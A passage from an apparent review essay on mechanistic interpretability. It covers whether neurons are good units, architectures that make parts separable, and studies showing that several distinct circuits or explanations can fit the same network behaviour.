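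Both sides could be right about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. This is plausible because GPT-2 small has 48 times as many MLP neurons as residual stream dimensions, and each neuron adds its own pattern to the stream, so the patterns have to overlap.

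The evidence so far suggests that neurons are much better units than most researchers believed in 2023, though they may not be the only good ones. Anyone could have inspected the cat-and-car neuron, but the accepted reading of it went uncorrected for about six years, far longer than the experiments would have taken.

### Training networks whose parts separate

A biologist has to work with an organ as it is, even if it does not divide neatly, whereas a network researcher can train a different network. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) argues for building systems that avoid entangling many features unless the entanglement greatly improves their predictions.

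The extreme case is an *additive model*, which gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

score = constant + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt)

In an additive model, debt acts only through *f*₂, so its effect can't depend on income. In the loan network, it does. Raising an applicant's debt from 1 to 3 lowers the score from 14 to 12 when income is 3, but leaves it at 4 when income is 1. No additive model can reproduce both results. Seet and colleagues note that additive models still compete with neural networks on spreadsheet-like data, especially small datasets, but most real-world problems involve interactions between inputs.

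Neural networks allow a compromise. Brain-inspired modular training, a method by Liu and colleagues, assigns each neuron a position and penalises long or strong connections, so related neurons tend to end up near one another. Seet and colleagues report that it made networks more modular and interpretable with a slight loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

In 2022, Anthropic tried to discourage superposition directly by changing the activation function of MLP neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that this change hurt performance, so the researchers added a step that partly let superposition back in. The resulting models performed about as well as ordinary ones, and human raters still found more of their neurons interpretable. But information may have moved to places the raters didn't examine, because the extra step made that possible.

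In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were small enough to follow by hand. Forcing more weights to zero made the models less capable at a given size, and the researchers had trouble scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

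Separability may not always require a trade-off. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new versions were. If the result extends to language models, some of the mess that earlier researchers considered a basic property of networks came from fixable faults in a particular design.

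Training can make parts more separate without making them correspond to the functions a researcher has in mind. A penalty on connections favours whatever division needs the fewest or shortest connections, and that division might have no part for honesty or debt. Findings about a separable network also don't automatically transfer to the ordinary one it replaces. A lender that switches to an additive model can see clearly how the new model treats debt, but it still won't know how the old one treated past applicants.

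## When several explanations fit the same complete record

Suppose researchers have settled the disputes in the previous section. They agree on which function to explain and that neurons are the parts, and they have written down the tests an explanation must pass. They could still find several explanations that pass every test but contradict one another.

Méloux and colleagues, in their paper on the dead salmon, give an example with two neurons. The input is 0 or 1. Neurons A and B each copy it, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is active. Suppose a circuit passes the test if it gives the same outputs as the whole network when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. Neuron A alone, neuron B alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

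### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would narrow it down to one value. If a clerk only ever weighs two parcels together, their individual weights are not identifiable, because no number of weighings will show what each one weighs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks and calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

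Buchner also couldn't tell whether one enzyme or a dozen caused fermentation, but his record had gaps, and samples taken during the fermentation would have helped. The record of the two-neuron network is complete, yet "A does it" and "B does it" both pass the test. Repeating the test won't change that, so only a different test could tell them apart.

Two explanations conflict in this sense only if they cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but differ in the algorithm they describe or in where they locate it in the network.

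### Two readings of one small network

A slightly larger example shows how a single circuit can have two readings. The function is *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This network computes it:

neuron 1 = max(0, x + y)

neuron 2 = max(0, 3x + 3y − 1)

output = 5 × neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
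| One of each | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the first reading, neuron 1 detects "at least one" (an activation of 1 or more) and neuron 2 detects "both" (an activation of 5). On the second, neuron 2 detects "at least one" (an activation of 2 or more) and neuron 1 detects "both" (an activation of 2). On either reading, the network outputs 1 for "at least one, but not both", and the labels fit every activation in the table.

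Activation patching can distinguish the two readings. In a run where one input is 1 and the other is 0, we replace neuron 1's activation with its value from a run where both inputs are 1. Neuron 1 is now 2, neuron 2 is still 2, and the output is 10 − 4 = 6, which counts as a 1 if the cut-off is 0.5. The first reading predicts this result, since neuron 1 still signals "at least one", while the second predicts 0, since neuron 1 now signals "both".

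Researchers summarise such tests with a score called *interchange accuracy*:

interchange accuracy = share of all pairs of inputs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output after the same swap

Two binary inputs have four combinations, which gives 16 pairs of a run to alter and a run to copy from. For neuron 1, the first reading is right on all 16 pairs and the second on 6, so intervening rules out the second reading in this network.

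### Listing every explanation of a trained network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations, starting with one that computes XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons. They used both of researchers' usual approaches, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

They judged a circuit by its *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which the circuit, run alone, gives a different answer from the whole network. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.

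| Question about one XOR network | Standard | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit does it? | Circuit error of 0 | 85 circuits |
| What does each neuron in a circuit compute? | Activations fit the proposed logic step | 536 readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network run? | Interchange accuracy of 1 | Both of the two they tried |
| Where does the algorithm run? | Interchange accuracy of 1 | 159 ways to assign the two algorithms' steps to neurons |

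The last two rows are the most troubling because all 159 of those assignments had passed the kind of test used to choose one explanation in the example above.

The other total, about 45,500 readings across the 85 circuits, probably overstates the problem. Méloux and colleagues print all 24 readings of a circuit in another XOR network. In half of them, the first neuron detects "not both" and the second detects "neither", and in the other half the roles are reversed. Those two assignments can't both be right, but some of the formulas are only roundabout ways of writing "at least one, but not both", and few people would count a change of notation as a different explanation.

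When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on more logic functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that fewer explanations would fit a language model, which has a great deal to learn. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

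Finding one of the 85 circuits and calling it *the* circuit is a conceptual error by the sorting test used throughout, because the records were complete and the interventions exact. Méloux and colleagues found no paper that states uniqueness as an assumption, but they found many phrases like "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit".

### Circuits with little in common in GPT-2

Two good circuits for the same task are enough to refute a claim of uniqueness, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 connections between components. They required a circuit to do the indirect-object task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

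The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks tested, pairs of good circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Next they ran 20 searches on the indirect-object task. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, but those 11 alone were enough to get over 90% of the prompts right, so the number of shared connections is a poor guide to how much of their function the circuits share.

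Chen and colleagues then cut the 11 down to three, which form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. The three alone scored 86.7%. Removing any one of them from the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so no single one is essential, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit that scored more than 80% on the whole task, although they found good ones after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. They interpret this as evidence against even a small essential core. I think it is better evidence that single removals miss a core whose members can substitute for one another.

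Each circuit was tested with the rest of the model switched off, so the experiment shows only that each can do the task alone. Chen and colleagues also hold that the model uses both circuits in an ordinary run, unlike backup heads, which matter mainly after an ablation. Their evidence for this is harder to interpret. Removing either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, even though most of the other circuit remained. Either the remaining circuit needed the 96 connections the two share, or the leftover connections interfered.

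### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about such circuits. It assumes that each connection adds its own amount to the score of every possible next token, and that the full model always scores the right name at least 2 points above every other token. If a circuit's scores all differ from the full model's by less than 1 point, the right name still scores highest. Two circuits that meet this condition therefore give the same answers, however few connections they share.

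The theorem assumes that two sets of connections with little overlap make nearly equal contributions. A counting argument gives a reason to expect such sets. Thirty connections have over a billion subsets. If each connection contributes a whole number of points between 1 and 1,000, no total can exceed 30,000, so many subsets must have the same total. In a real model, the totals have to match for every relevant token on every prompt, which is far more demanding. The theorem explains how low-overlap circuits could arise, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

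### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two circuits that differ also work differently. It studies five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was copying. After a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, the model should continue with "D".

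They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed sample, with three fresh sets of prompts for each, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their connections on average, while those from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new prompts.

Several tests suggested that the differences had little to do with the computation:

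- Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for just one. In the largest model this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition they came from, and by 73 points on the others.
- In every model but the smallest, adding the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common connections lacked.
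- They copied the residual stream at the last position from a run with words of one frequency into a run with words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied stream at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both runs used the same band.

The swap is especially useful because it used the whole model, so it doesn't depend on how anyone extracted the circuits.

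They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The copying result is therefore unlikely to come from a method that cannot tell different mechanisms apart.

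### Two competent analysts

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts who studied the same model would file the same explanation. The question is practical because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and varied seven choices an analyst must make, including the search method, the replacement values and the measure of success. Every setting came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used.

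Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41% of the total, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, at 28%, placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

Mahale knew of the Pythia result and tested whether these circuits, too, were interchangeable underneath. For each pair, the test was whether both circuits succeeded on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but circuits with those success rates would agree on about 59.7% by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

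kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

The ratio here is 0.006 / 0.403, or about 0.015, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Knowing which prompts one circuit gets right barely helps predict which ones another gets right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not one mechanism described in different ways.

### Are the circuits interchangeable?

The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they asked different things of different circuits.

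| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The words in the prompts | The analyst's settings |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's own, except in the smallest model | From 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size |
| Main test | Do a circuit's parts help on other inputs? | Do two circuits succeed on the same prompts? |

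A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes do little better than picking one of the two names at random. Two circuits that perform at chance aren't two versions of a mechanism, so their disagreement is little evidence about whether the mechanism is unique. Poor accuracy can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the large circuits, which mostly got the answer right.

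The Pythia study has the same gap. Its circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of individual prompts, but two circuits that are each right 92% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or 85%. The reported agreement is close to what chance would produce, so it is weak evidence that the circuits behave alike on particular prompts.

Both findings could be true. Two circuits might carry out the same main computation, while each lacks some of the connections that the full model uses on difficult prompts. They would then perform equally well overall but fail on different examples. Calculating kappa for the Pythia circuits and running the transfer tests on Mahale's more accurate ones would do much to settle whether this is the case. For now, the evidence for a single mechanism is stronger for copying than for the indirect-object task.

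### If prediction and control are enough

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Engineers want explanations that help them predict and change a model's behavior, and two different explanations can both do that.

This is reasonable for predicting a network's outputs, but controlling them is harder. In the network with neurons A and B, "A does it" predicts every output correctly. But someone who relies on that explanation to switch the output off will ablate A, and the output will stay on because B is still active. The same difficulty arises with the separate groups of neurons that Yavuz found. Either group could flip an answer, so anyone who wants to prevent the flip has to know about both.

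Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that the best explanation depends on what people want it for and how precise it has to be. Crude steering, for example, needs less precision than a safety guarantee. But they want an explanation to match the model's internal steps as well as its outputs, and they think the network already contains an ideal explanation that it should match. The XOR networks call into question whether that ideal is unique at the level of detail people can use.

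So the reply works for people who state in advance how they will use an explanation and then test it for that use, but it offers little to a regulator who receives two filings with conflicting answers, "early layers" in one and "late layers" in the other.

### One mechanism, described more abstractly

Another reply is that the circuits are different versions of one mechanism, just as two programs can use the same sorting method with their instructions laid out differently.

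Researchers need a way to decide when two mechanisms are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They test for this without naming the algorithm. They alter a model only in components that the task doesn't need, which should leave the algorithm intact. If a second model uses the same algorithm, the altered copy should resemble the second model internally about as often as it resembles its own original. The score is 1 if the comparison can't distinguish the two models and 0 if it always can.

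Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written ways of checking whether ten numbers are 1 to 10 in some order. Four sort the numbers first, and two count. The sorting methods scored an average of 0.43 against each other and 0.01 against the counting methods. On the indirect-object task, the averages were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Researchers can therefore measure, at least roughly, whether two mechanisms are the same, although the test needs a known circuit to determine which components are safe to alter.

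The reply fits the Pythia results well. It fits less well with the XOR readings that give the same two neurons opposite roles, because those readings conflict at the level at which people stated them. Uniting the circuits under a more abstract description also leaves less of the original localization claim. For example, "The model finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came next" may be true of all 75 circuits, but it doesn't specify a location.

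### Stricter standards

The last reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations. In the network with neurons A and B, Méloux and colleagues show that intervening on single neurons is enough to rule out all but one circuit. With an input of 1, setting A to zero leaves the network's output at 1, but a circuit containing only A would output 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when B is set to zero. The only explanation left is the circuit with both neurons, which locates the function in two places.

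It is less clear how far this extends. The 159 assignments in the XOR network had already passed every swap test on the neurons they mention. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out, which might reduce the number of explanations that fit, but they didn't test this. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit is enough, and ask why one extra neuron should disqualify a completely different explanation. Showing that a circuit is minimal also takes a lot of computation because, as *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out, every smaller circuit must be ruled out.

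Stricter testing can at least expose bad circuits. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any one belongs to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this leniency raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points in the largest Pythia model. They recommend testing only the selected connections, repeating each search at least three times, and retaining the connections that most searches find.

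Analysts could also be stricter by agreeing on settings. When Mahale compared only analyses that used the same measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, statements still differed 59% of the time. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, they differed 27% of the time. A standards body could get near-perfect agreement by fixing all seven choices, but the analysts would then agree because they had followed the same instructions. If the body had fixed the choices differently, they might have placed the same behaviour in different layers.

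### One place for each function

Revisions in biology mostly replaced one assignment of a function with a better one. Biologists replaced zymase with a series of enzymes, and Munk's single visual area with several areas that do different jobs. Anyone who searches this way assumes that a function has one definite place or set of places, and that good enough data would reveal it. The assumption held up well for fermentation, because a given enzyme either catalyses a given reaction or doesn't. It is now doubtful for trained networks, at least when the "place" of a function means a small set of parts that can perform it alone.

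Even when several circuits explain a function, the function need not be spread throughout the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 copying circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size, and the copying circuit did better every time. Mahale also found that, when circuit size was held fixed, statements based on real circuits varied less than statements based on random ones. These studies cover a few narrow tasks in small models, so they don't show that every function has several locations. A behaviour that depends on one scarce piece of information may well have a single bottleneck.

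Many questions about location still have a single answer. Anyone can look up how much a given head adds to the score for "Mary" on a given prompt, and what happens when that head's activation is set to a particular value. Some claims about location are also wrong. For 69 of the 75 copying circuits, removing the circuit's connections left the model unable to copy a single test sequence correctly, so it would be wrong to claim that the rest of the model could copy them without those connections.
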